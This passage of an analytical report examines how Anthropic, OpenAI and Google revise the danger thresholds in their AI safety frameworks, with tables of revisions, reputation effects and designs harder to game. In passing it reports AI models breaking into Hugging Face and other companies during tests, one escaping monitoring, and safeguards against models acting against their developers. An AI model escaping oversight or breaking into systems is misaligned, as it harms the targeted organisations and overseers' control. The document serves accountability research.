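Both reasons rest on facts Anthropic could have known before May 2025, which makes the date of the change look suspicious. The timing could also be innocent, because a company may not read its security standard closely until it has to meet it. The change would be evasion if Anthropic could not have met the old standard for Opus 4, but no public evidence shows that it couldn't. Anthropic might have met it with temporary measures, or with the same measures it used under the new text.

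Seven weeks before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic had also withdrawn its 2023 promise to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3" (the table's March 2025 row), which Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes. When Opus 4 came out, the policy described the capabilities that would call for ASL-4, but not the safeguards, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) left to "a future update". So when Anthropic tested Opus 4 and concluded that it did not need ASL-4, it had not settled what it would do if the model did. The changelog records the withdrawal, but the summary on Anthropic's policy page mentions the new commitment to reconsider thresholds, but not the promise it replaced.

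### The end of Anthropic's pause promise

The largest rewrite came on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0. Version 2.2 had described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* summarises the original rule as a promise to pause if Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0 turned the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and promised a delay only in certain situations involving competitors.

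Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, the capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites RAND, which describes the strongest level of protection against theft as "currently not possible".

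These reasons rest on the argument that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. A pause would therefore prevent less harm than Anthropic had assumed. This may be correct, but it was nearly as true in 2023, and Anthropic acknowledges that it already expected some later safeguards to be out of reach for one company. It had hoped that governments would have stepped in by then, and the new evidence was mainly that they had not.

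Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached the lower of two research thresholds, the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher. The timing is less damaging than it looks, because crossing that threshold would not have stopped the company. It required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had applied since Opus 4, and a written case that the model's own aims posed an acceptable risk. Anthropic had just published a report of that kind for Claude Opus 4.6.

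The higher threshold, a "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of AI development, carried much more demanding requirements. At minimum, version 2.2 required security that could protect the model from state-level attackers. The current edition calls for Anthropic to complete ambitious research projects on security, and makes protection at roughly that level only a recommendation to the industry. Less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic told investors that it had crossed the new version of this threshold. The two definitions differ, so Anthropic might not have concluded that it had crossed the old one, but the old promise was probably close to taking effect when Anthropic withdrew it.

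Anthropic could have defined its still-undefined higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet. It rejected this option, writing that it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Withdrawing a promise openly is more honest than quietly defining it so that it requires little, though the public loses the same protection either way.

Version 3.0 also dropped the entry on cyberattacks, and with it Anthropic's promise to investigate them. Version 2.2 had no threshold for cyber operations but listed them as a capability under "ongoing assessment". Anthropic had promised to consult experts, run tests and document important results, and it planned to set a threshold later if one seemed necessary. The current table also omits radiological and nuclear weapons, which had shared a threshold with chemical and biological ones.

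### More detailed definitions, from April to July 2026

Anthropic then revised the new thresholds three times. Version 3.0 had described faster research as compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. After readers pointed out that this was ambiguous, Anthropic specified on 2 April that it meant progress in what AI can do, not researchers' productivity. The current definition has no fixed years. Its baseline is the fastest sustained pace without much help from AI, which is harder to double than a seven-year average. Anthropic said on its policy page that the April revision did not significantly change the policy's substance. It concedes "some substantive changes" to this definition in the changelog.

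On 26 May it revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to match more closely the danger it had in mind. In 2025 a model met the threshold if it could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Now a model must be able to replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists in work on a weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The new wording gives evaluators a clearer comparison, but the threshold is probably also harder to meet.

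The third revision, the July clarification about steady progress, came a week before the cutoff date for the August risk report. By then, Anthropic's estimates of its own acceleration were nearing the threshold. Detailed definitions make later evasion harder because they leave less room for interpretation, but writing the details after seeing the first results makes evasion easier.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

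OpenAI published its first safety framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on 18 December 2023 and called it a "living document". The April 2025 edition kept only the top two of the original four risk levels, High and Critical, and no longer gave persuasion its own threshold. Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now handle persuasion through regulation or its ordinary rules for using models.

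The same edition introduced the clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements after a rival releases a poorly protected system. OpenAI adopted the clause three months before first treating a product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology. There appears to be no public case of OpenAI using the clause.

An escape clause written in advance is better than a later amendment in one way, because everyone can read its conditions before they apply. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is also weak. Suppose safeguards score from 0 to 10, OpenAI is at 8 and a rival releases a similar system at 2. OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective. If every developer had such a clause, the least careful one would lower the standard for all the others. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully rise could prevent this, but it is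 the hardest to check. Each company could argue that its step added little to the danger its rivals had already created.

### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's highest threshold is the clearest case of a developer setting a threshold before deciding how to respond to it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from April 2025, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to a Critical model. In place of that response, OpenAI was required to halt development until it had specified its safeguards, which gave it a reason to write them early. It had still not published them when Astra approached the threshold sixteen months later.

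| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra; began monitoring all Astra use that involved tools |
| 18 August | Said it was rewriting the framework; had paused about two weeks of one kind of training and was holding back its largest planned run |
| 28 August | Restarted the largest run |
| 1 September | Confirmed Astra as its first Critical model |
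| 3 September | Began releasing Astra to selected customers |
| 28 September | Was still working on a framework for its new practices |

By 18 August, OpenAI had partly done what the 2025 text required. The pause covered only the reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) meant to prepare models for release. Constantin reports that the new monitoring samples every token and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

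Whether this satisfied the rule depends on the meaning of "specified". On a generous reading, OpenAI specified safeguards when it announced and applied the monitoring and other controls, and could then resume development. On a strict reading, the rule requires a written Critical standard that outsiders can compare with the company's practice, and OpenAI confirmed and released a Critical model without publishing one. The public documents do not show whether all development of Astra ever stopped. In August OpenAI could also have argued that it had no duty to halt because it had not yet confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold, though it did so only two days before the release.

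OpenAI declared the crossing itself, accepted a large computing burden and limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, so this was not a case of lowering the threshold to release a model. Still, it is now rewriting its strictest rule after a model has crossed the threshold and while customers are using it. A new rule requiring a long halt would imply that the company acted wrongly in September.

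### Google's revisions

Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The September 2025 edition added harmful manipulation to the dangers that have critical levels, and the April 2026 edition added lower "tracked" levels. Both changes gave Google more to watch for, and neither is known to be linked to a particular model that was about to fail.

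Google has less need to amend its document than the others, because the document already lets it update an alert threshold after a model reaches it. Such a change might not appear in any version history. Google's clean record of revisions is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than the same record would be at Anthropic, where changing a threshold means a new edition.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and reinterpretation without amendment

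A developer can also keep a threshold's wording and announce a new interpretation of it. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity, its first model at that level. The model had passed the indicative thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests. In one, it broke into 80 percent of the simulated networks, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor.

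Under the framework, High cyber capability calls for safeguards against misuse by customers. The dispute is about a further requirement for safeguards against the model itself acting against OpenAI when staff use it internally. OpenAI wrote in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. Readers could think that every High cyber model needed these internal safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when such capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said it would make this clearer in future versions.

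The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore California's SB 53. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported the exchange that followed. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, because tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy in the model. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, found the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of companies.

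The April 2025 post on OpenAI's rewrite is useful evidence because it was written ten months before the dispute, when its author had no stake in it. The post says safeguards against misaligned models are "probably" required for large-scale internal use at High cyber capability. Its author therefore reached the stricter reading unprompted, but was not certain of it.

OpenAI's case also depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy, and the system card has evidence on both sides. OpenAI concedes that it has no robust test for this ability and relied on substitutes. It writes that the results of the simulated break-ins suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios it was given by the security company Irregular.

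OpenAI applied a different burden of proof to each half of its rule. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it held back the safeguards for autonomy because it did not yet have evidence that the model had the ability. If it had used the cautious standard for both, it would probably have needed the internal safeguards. OpenAI monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and it concedes in the card that this would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report that the stricter reading would require.

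California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation in February, and no finding or penalty over this model appears to have followed. Several states wrote to OpenAI on 4 August that it may have violated state and federal law, but their letter, the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), concerns the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. This shows that OpenAI was too confident in its judgments about autonomy, but because a different model was involved, it does not prove a breach in February.

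The reinterpretation also avoided the formal notice that SB 53 requires for a material change to a framework. A company that calls the change a clarification can argue that it changed nothing. OpenAI did publish its interpretation on the day of the release, in a note near the end of a long technical document. The promised clearer wording has not appeared in a new public edition of the framework.

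### Signs of learning and of evasion

Four features of a revision help show whether it reflects learning or evasion: when it happened, whether it loosened the rule, how much notice the public got and who approved it.

| Revision | Timing | Direction | Notice | Approval | Most likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testing rules, October 2024 | After a year of use | Mostly looser | Published with reasons and past shortfalls | Board | Learning, with some convenience |
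| Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4, March 2025 | Seven weeks before Opus 4 | Looser | In the changelog, missing from the web summary | Board | Unresolved |
| Anthropic's exclusion of insiders, May 2025 | Eight days before Opus 4 | Looser | Published with reasons | Board | Suspicious, unproven |
| Anthropic's pause promise, February 2026 | Before any model needed the higher safeguards | Looser promises, more reporting | Long public explanation | Board | Open retreat |
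| Anthropic's definitions, April–July 2026 | As its own estimates approached the threshold | Mostly a higher bar | Published with reasons | Board | Partly learning |
| OpenAI's rival clause, April 2025 | Three months before its first High product | Looser | Published in advance | OpenAI | Escape clause, apparently unused |
| OpenAI's reading of the cyber rule, February 2026 | Day of release | Looser than the stricter reading | Note in a system card | OpenAI, without an amendment | Strongest signs of evasion |
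| OpenAI's Critical level, since August 2026 | With the first model at the threshold | Stricter monitoring; new text unknown | Announced, not yet published | OpenAI | Too early to judge |
| Google's tracked levels, April 2026 | No known link to a model | Stricter | Published | Google | Learning |

Even honest revisions to a threshold will cluster around the time models get close to it, because most of the evidence about it arrives then. This makes the timing of a revision easy to misread. The stated reason is a better guide, particularly whether it depends on something the developer could not have known earlier. Anthropic could not have known earlier that biology tests would stop giving conclusive results, but it could have made its argument about insiders earlier.

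Developers give little notice of changes to their safety rules, though doing so takes little effort. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it can change the policy without any warning. eBay gave sellers about two months' notice of its stricter badge in 2009. If developers gave similar notice before loosening a safety rule, staff and outsiders could object while the old rule still applied.

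The same people handled all of Anthropic's revisions, so the approval process does little to distinguish them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change to the policy, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since April 2026, the Trust has had to approve the outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports, but it cannot veto changes to the policy those reports apply.

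A rule written into law is harder for a developer to rewrite, but California's SB 53 leaves each developer free to loosen its own framework. In August 2026 OpenAI called for the law to go further, after lobbying against it the year before. An expert quoted in Fortune (2026) thought stricter rules might also help OpenAI by holding back competitors.

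## What publication does to reputations

Reputation is one of the few things that can stop a developer from rewriting its own thresholds. Publishing a threshold affects the developer's reputation in several ways, some of which have little to do with how safe its models are.

### A pass becomes a seal of safety

A threshold divides a scale into two categories. People who see only the category treat all cases on the same side alike and exaggerate the difference between cases just either side of the line. Anderson and Magruder (2012), in *Learning from the Crowd*, measured this on the review site Yelp, which rounds restaurants' average ratings to the nearest half star. They compared restaurants close to the rounding points and found that an extra half star made restaurants sell out 19 percentage points more often. The effect was larger where diners had less information from other sources.

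People outside an AI developer have very little other information about whether a model could help someone make a weapon, so they probably rely on the verdict even more. A verdict of "below the threshold" can also seem to cover dangers that nobody tested for. No study like the Yelp one appears to have examined how customers respond to such verdicts, but the press has read safety frameworks in a similar way.

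Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described Anthropic's original policy as a "binary trigger", under which the company would stop training at a threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. The policy had required specified safeguards, not certainty. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company had bound itself. The policy had always allowed revision, even of key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. But the impression was somewhat understandable, because Anthropic had worded version 2.2 so firmly.

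Anthropic gained from this impression. According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, the original stance had made it known as one of the most safety-focused companies in the field. It got credit for a firmer promise than it had made, then lost trust in 2026 for breaking that firmer promise.

### How five stars became normal

A good rating also means less once nearly everyone has one. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) studied a large online labour market where employers rate freelancers from one to five stars when a job ends. The share of jobs that earned five stars rose from about a third early on to more than four-fifths within ten years.

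Better freelancers could have caused the rise, so Filippas, Horton and Golden looked for signs of quality that were free of social pressure. The platform had begun asking employers for a private rating that the freelancer would not see. Public ratings kept rising while private ones did not. The researchers also found that written comments of the same tone came with more stars in later years. Private ratings began to rise too when the platform started showing them, in combined form, to other employers. The researchers concluded that much of the increase came from lower standards.

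They attribute this to employers' reluctance to harm the people they rate. A rating's effect depends on what others receive, so four stars helps a freelancer when the average is 3.8 but hurts when it is 4.8. Reluctant employers therefore give five, which raises the average and makes four stars even more damaging for the next freelancer.

AI developers rate their own models, so pity for the rated party can't explain any drift in their labels, but self-interest or a moving standard of comparison could. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry. Suppose each new model raises the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over the best existing one. After ten models the chance has risen by one percentage point, though each developer could truthfully report that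 its own model added little. OpenAI's biology threshold avoids this problem by using a fixed 2021 baseline.

The label "low risk" shows no clear inflation so far. METR called the risk from automated research at Anthropic very low in its review of the February 2026 report, and low in its review of the August one. The rating got worse as models became more capable, which is the opposite of what happened to the freelancers. But these are only two verdicts, both from an outside evaluator.

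OpenAI's "High" designation has become more common since July 2025. Models did become more capable, so real improvement is a more likely cause than drift in the label. Even so, the public learns less from the designation when most leading models have it. There is better evidence of drift in the consequences of a label, since OpenAI began releasing Astra before it had published a safeguards standard for Critical models. An outside evaluator could test for drift in the labels themselves by applying one unchanged standard to old and new models, which would serve the same purpose as the private ratings.

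### Silence and the race to the top

If some companies prove that they are safe, observers will think worse of those that stay silent. Suppose four companies have true safety levels of 8, 6, 4 and 2, which outsiders cannot see. If all are silent, outsiders assume the average, 5, for each. The company at 8 gains by proving its level, and outsiders then assume the average of the other three, 4, for each of them. Now the company at 6 gains by proving its own level, and so on until outsiders know all four levels.

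A published safety framework doesn't prove that a company is careful, because a careless company can write one just as easily. Reputational pressure may therefore lead companies to publish frameworks without becoming safer. The pressure also doesn't reach every company. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies and found no public framework from three of them, the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

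Anthropic had counted on such pressure when it published its policy in 2023, hoping for a "race to the top" in which companies compete to have better safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reports some successes: OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, some companies built similar filters against help with biological weapons, and the ideas influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union.

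The thresholds did not produce the agreement about risks that Anthropic wanted. It had planned to cite each crossing as evidence when it asked other companies and governments to act. But it was unsure whether models had crossed them, which left it with what it calls "a weak external case" for asking.

Anthropic was assessing its own influence, so its favourable findings need support from other sources. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary highly critical of the 2026 rewrite, also credits the policy with influencing OpenAI and DeepMind. Both companies published their frameworks after Anthropic, which is consistent with that claim. For companies that published after the Seoul summit, political pressure is at least as good an explanation, because they had promised governments a framework.

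Companies mostly copied each other in having a framework at all. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a company that adopted all the best practices found among twelve developers would score 54 percent, while the median developer scored 18 percent. In a real race to the top, companies would have copied more of each other's best practices.

A single, easily described practice seems to spread faster. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators the same access to models as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*

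The pressure can also discourage companies from making or keeping commitments. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. When Anthropic dropped its pause promise, Semafor quoted one of its executives as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

### Scorecards for safety frameworks

Outsiders have scored the frameworks, which makes the companies easier to compare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8 percent. The table compares the median score with that of an imaginary company that matched the best developer on every criterion.

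| Area | Median | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

Most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody has listed yet. All scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, because they relied on words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Plans for loss of control mostly described research still to be done. Many companies said only that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

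These scores are low partly because the researchers held a young industry to the standards of much older ones, as they acknowledge. The ranking is therefore more informative than the percentages. The scores also measure what a company promises in a document, not whether it keeps those promises.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, whose latest edition is from summer 2026, covers company practices beyond the frameworks. One 2025 edition used 33 indicators in six areas. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest grade, a C+.

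A framework score is easy to game because a company can raise it by rewriting a document. SaferAI's researchers published quotations, reasons and suggested improvements for all 780 combinations of company and criterion. These can help an honest company find real gaps, but a company that only wants a higher score could use them as a list of sentences to add. For instance, it might give an existing manager the title of chief risk officer and change nothing else.

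No public evidence shows that a company has reworded its framework to get a better score. Anthropic's version 3.0 fits that explanation poorly because it gave up firm pause commitments, which SaferAI's criteria favour, though it also added regular Risk Reports and outside review, which should help a score. Companies also have a reason not to seek a higher score, because a precise promise scores better than a vague one but is easier to break, and breaking it is easier to punish under California's law. Scorers could test for gaming by checking a year later whether the audit or appointment promised in each new sentence had happened.

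### Danger ratings as advertising

Calling a model dangerous also implies that it is powerful, so some critics suspect that developers' warnings are partly marketing. Rzeczpospolita's *„Wstrzymać pracę nad AI”* reports that Anthropic published a warning about self-improving AI only days after confidentially filing for a share offering. Critics noted that such warnings encourage strict regulation, which would hit smaller competitors hardest because they can't afford large safety departments.

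A warning can be sincere even if its timing is suspicious, and developers have made real sacrifices after announcing dangers. Rzeczpospolita reports that Anthropic held back its flagship Mythos model for fear of cyberattacks. OpenAI took on the burden of monitoring and restricting Astra.

The harm to share offerings is less clear. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because, given everything happening with safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment". Hindustan Times treats the remark partly as a dig at Anthropic, and OpenAI had already indicated it was unlikely to be ready before 2027.

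Anthropic's IPO prospectus both warned about AI's risks and promoted the company. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, counted roughly 80 pages of risks among its 261. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had used about 38 of 277. Anthropic told investors that its returns on safety spending were unclear, but also that "the market will reward" trustworthy AI. Long lists of risks protect a company against lawsuits, so they are weak evidence of either candour or boasting.

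Danger ratings have drawbacks for developers, so they are unlikely to be only advertising. They may still help developers, since the same announcement can frighten a regulator and impress an investor. Restricted access can even make a model seem more valuable.

### The reaction to Anthropic's November determination

These effects were tested on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for accelerating AI research. Its shares began trading nine days later.

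The harshest public criticism came on 18 November, when *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about it, and of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. It concluded that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". According to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organised the statement. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 signatories, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible.

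The Future of Life Institute's chair, Max Tegmark, and its president, Anthony Aguirre, also signed. In the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Tegmark calls Anthropic "the most guilty" of the AI companies and says it boasts to investors that self-improvement is its competitive advantage. Aguirre wants Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improving AI and to push for laws that would make its competitors stop too. Readers of the institute's index, which grades AI companies, should know that the institute was also campaigning against one of them.

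The institute's criticism cites METR's finding that development had sped up nearly twofold and Anthropic's earlier statement that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but does not mention Anthropic's later admission that it had met it. The institute objects to the acceleration itself, so a more candid announcement would not have answered its criticism. Anthropic had given METR the data and written the prospectus, and its critics used both against it, so other developers may conclude that disclosing less is safer.

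Although Anthropic also had the highest score in SaferAI's comparison, *The MisAnthropic Statement* says it singles out the company because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". The signatories were judging Anthropic against its own claims rather than its rivals' behaviour. Their charge that it "quietly" weakened its pledges is only partly fair. The company explained the end of its pause promise at length, though it had been less open about withdrawing its promise to define ASL-4. A developer that promises little has less of a reputation to lose, which may be why xAI appears to have drawn no comparable campaign when it exceeded one of its own numeric limits in 2025.

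The determination did not deter investors. The prospectus version of 10 November, which contained it, gave a price range of $70 to $78 a share, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic-IPO* (2026). Anthropic sold the shares at $83, above that range. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, 17 percent above the offer price. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) calls the offering the biggest in history and says the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11 percent since early October.

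These prices don't show what investors thought of the determination. Economists usually measure the effect of news by comparing a share's price just before and just after it, but Anthropic's shares were not yet trading on 10 November. There were also other strong influences on the price. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) quotes an analyst who thought some buyers simply feared missing a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company. It also cites an estimate that index-tracking funds, which don't choose shares based on safety policies, would buy up to 30 percent of the offered shares by the end of the year.

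Estimates of Anthropic's value fell before the listing. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that prospective buyers put it at up to $2 trillion in early October and at $1.4–1.5 trillion after a briefing on the company's finances. The range fell to $1.2–1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 index dropped 6.4 percent on 5 November. METR published its reports on Anthropic that same day, but the general fall in share prices is enough to explain the lower range. The safest conclusion is that crossing a danger threshold did not prevent a record share sale, though its effect on the price is unknown.

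Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's questions about the statement. Its founders had told investors in a letter that developing AI safely might require slowing progress, according to Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. Soon after the listing, the company announced a delay.

### Whether lost trust has changed conduct

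Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes him as wanting to "hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026) reports that the start moved from November to January 2027. Anthropic also introduced a rule against using a model to speed up further development in the 14 days after its training. Amodei wants the law to require breaks of 60 to 90 days between model generations.

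This is the best candidate for a case where reputation changed how a developer acted at a threshold. The delay was costly, concerned the danger the threshold measures, and came within weeks of the criticism. But Amodei had called for a slower pace in September, before the determination or the statement. Anthropic had also just crossed a threshold that called for more security work, so the policy may have prompted the delay. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, Amodei said the decision was not linked to any known or suspected incident, and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress. None of these accounts shows that criticism influenced him.

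Earlier cases give less support to the idea that criticism changes what developers do:

| Case | Outside pressure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4, May 2025 | Obsolete reported that Anthropic had dropped it | Called the 2023 policy "outdated" and did not restore the promise |
| xAI's limit on lying, 2025 | A critic pointed out a breach | Kept the limit in its next framework, then dropped it in June 2026 |
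| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | The Midas Project alleged a breach of OpenAI's framework | Denied it; promised clearer wording that has not appeared |
| Anthropic's definition of faster research, April 2026 | Readers called it ambiguous | Clarified the text |
| Google's Gemini, September 2026 | The *Wall Street Journal* asked about security incidents | Disclosed that the model had broken into three companies during a test |

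Criticism changed a definition in one case and a disclosure in another. The Google case, which KTVU reports, did not involve a threshold. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite is the strongest evidence that fear of criticism is not enough to stop a company from rewriting its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* anticipated that some people would be upset, and the company went ahead anyway.

A company's reputation may matter more among its own employees, who can leave. SaferAI's researchers cite evidence that companies respond to public evaluation particularly when it affects hiring or relations with regulators. City AM reports that the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in early 2026, partly over changes to its safety policy. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, a decision KTVU attributed to concerns raised by the company's own researchers.

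The public cases also leave out breaches that developers considered but rejected for fear of the reaction. If reputation works mainly as a deterrent, outsiders cannot see its successes. The best evidence would be records of the meetings where executives decided whether to keep a threshold, but developers do not publish them.

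## Designs that are harder to game

Concern for its reputation does not reliably stop a developer from gaming its own threshold. Other remedies change the rule so that developers gain less by gaming it, or change who takes the measurement. Economists have studied changes to the rule mostly in theory, and AI companies only began letting outsiders work inside their organizations in 2026.

### Secret and random rules

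People who don't know which result will count can't prepare for that result alone. Jeremy Bentham made this argument in 1830 about civil service exams, where candidates who can't predict the questions have to study the whole syllabus. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when the argument holds.

In one model, an employer wants an employee to work on two tasks, but only the employee knows which is easier. If the employer announces in advance how much each task counts, and pay rises in proportion to results, some employees will always work on the easier task alone. The employer can instead commit to a random draw that decides which task counts for more.

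Suppose a developer has ten weeks to make a model safer in biology and cybersecurity. Each week of work adds 10 points to the biology score or 8 to the cybersecurity score. A regulator could reward the average of the two scores, or toss a coin after the ten weeks and reward only one.

| Developer's choice | Reward for the average | Reward after a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| All ten weeks on biology | 50 | 100 or 0 |
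| Five weeks on each | 45 | 50 or 40 |

Under the average, the developer ignores cybersecurity. The coin toss leaves the expected rewards at 50 and 45 but makes ignoring cybersecurity risky. A developer that dislikes risk will split its time, but one that is indifferent to risk will still work only on biology.

Ederer and colleagues find that a transparent rule does better than a random one when the employee doesn't privately know which task is easier, when the employee is not risk-averse enough, or when the employer does not need both tasks done. Randomness does best when the employee only slightly prefers one task, or when results are measured precisely and the employee strongly dislikes risk. However, employees want higher pay for bearing the risk that randomness adds. The comparison also covers only simple pay rules, and a sufficiently complicated transparent contract could do better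 still.

AI developers meet two of these conditions. They know more than outsiders about which dangers are easy to reduce, and a model's safety in biology does not make up for danger in cybersecurity. It is unclear whether they dislike risk enough, since a company that spends billions on uncertain research may accept an unpredictable test.

There is little practical evidence that hiding a formula stops gaming. Ederer and colleagues describe law schools that cut full-time places or created jobs for their own graduates to rise in the published *U.S. News* ranking. *U.S. News* said it would reveal less about its method, but the example shows only that a published formula invites gaming.

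Hiding a safety threshold would also make the developer less accountable. A critic caught xAI exceeding its limit on lying because the limit was public. Whoever holds a secret threshold could change it after seeing the result, and a developer that wrote its own threshold would know it even if nobody else did.

A compromise is to publish the threshold, the scoring rule and the required action, while an outside body keeps the test questions private. This makes it much harder to train a model to pass a particular test. It doesn't prevent weak elicitation, because a developer can test a model badly without knowing the questions in advance. The outside body would also have to run the test, preferably without the developer recording the questions. Outsiders also can't criticize questions they can't see. They could object to MASK's question about woolly mammoths only because they could read it,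 so the outside body should publish old questions as it replaces them.

### Several small steps instead of one

In the earlier example of a 100-point capability test, staying below 50 was worth 200 to the developer and hiding m points cost 2m², so the developer would hide up to 10 points. If the same safeguards instead arrived in four stages, at widely spaced scores, avoiding each stage would be worth 50. The developer would then hide at most 5 points, because hiding more would cost over 50.

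| Number of steps | Value of avoiding each | Most points worth hiding | Total range of true scores where hiding pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 10 | 10 points |
| 4 | 50 | 5 | 20 points |
| 16 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 40 points |

Quadrupling the number of steps halves the largest distortion but doubles the range of true scores in which some distortion is worthwhile. If models' true scores are spread evenly, the total hidden capability stays the same. Small steps are still an improvement if badly understating one model's capability is worse than slightly understating several models' capabilities, which seems likely for catastrophic risks.

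The best evidence that a sudden jump at a threshold causes gaming comes from Pakistan, where wage earners stopped bunching just below tax thresholds once a reform removed the jumps in their tax bills. The main drawback of phasing in commitments is complexity, because each step needs its own decision and some safeguards can't be introduced in parts.

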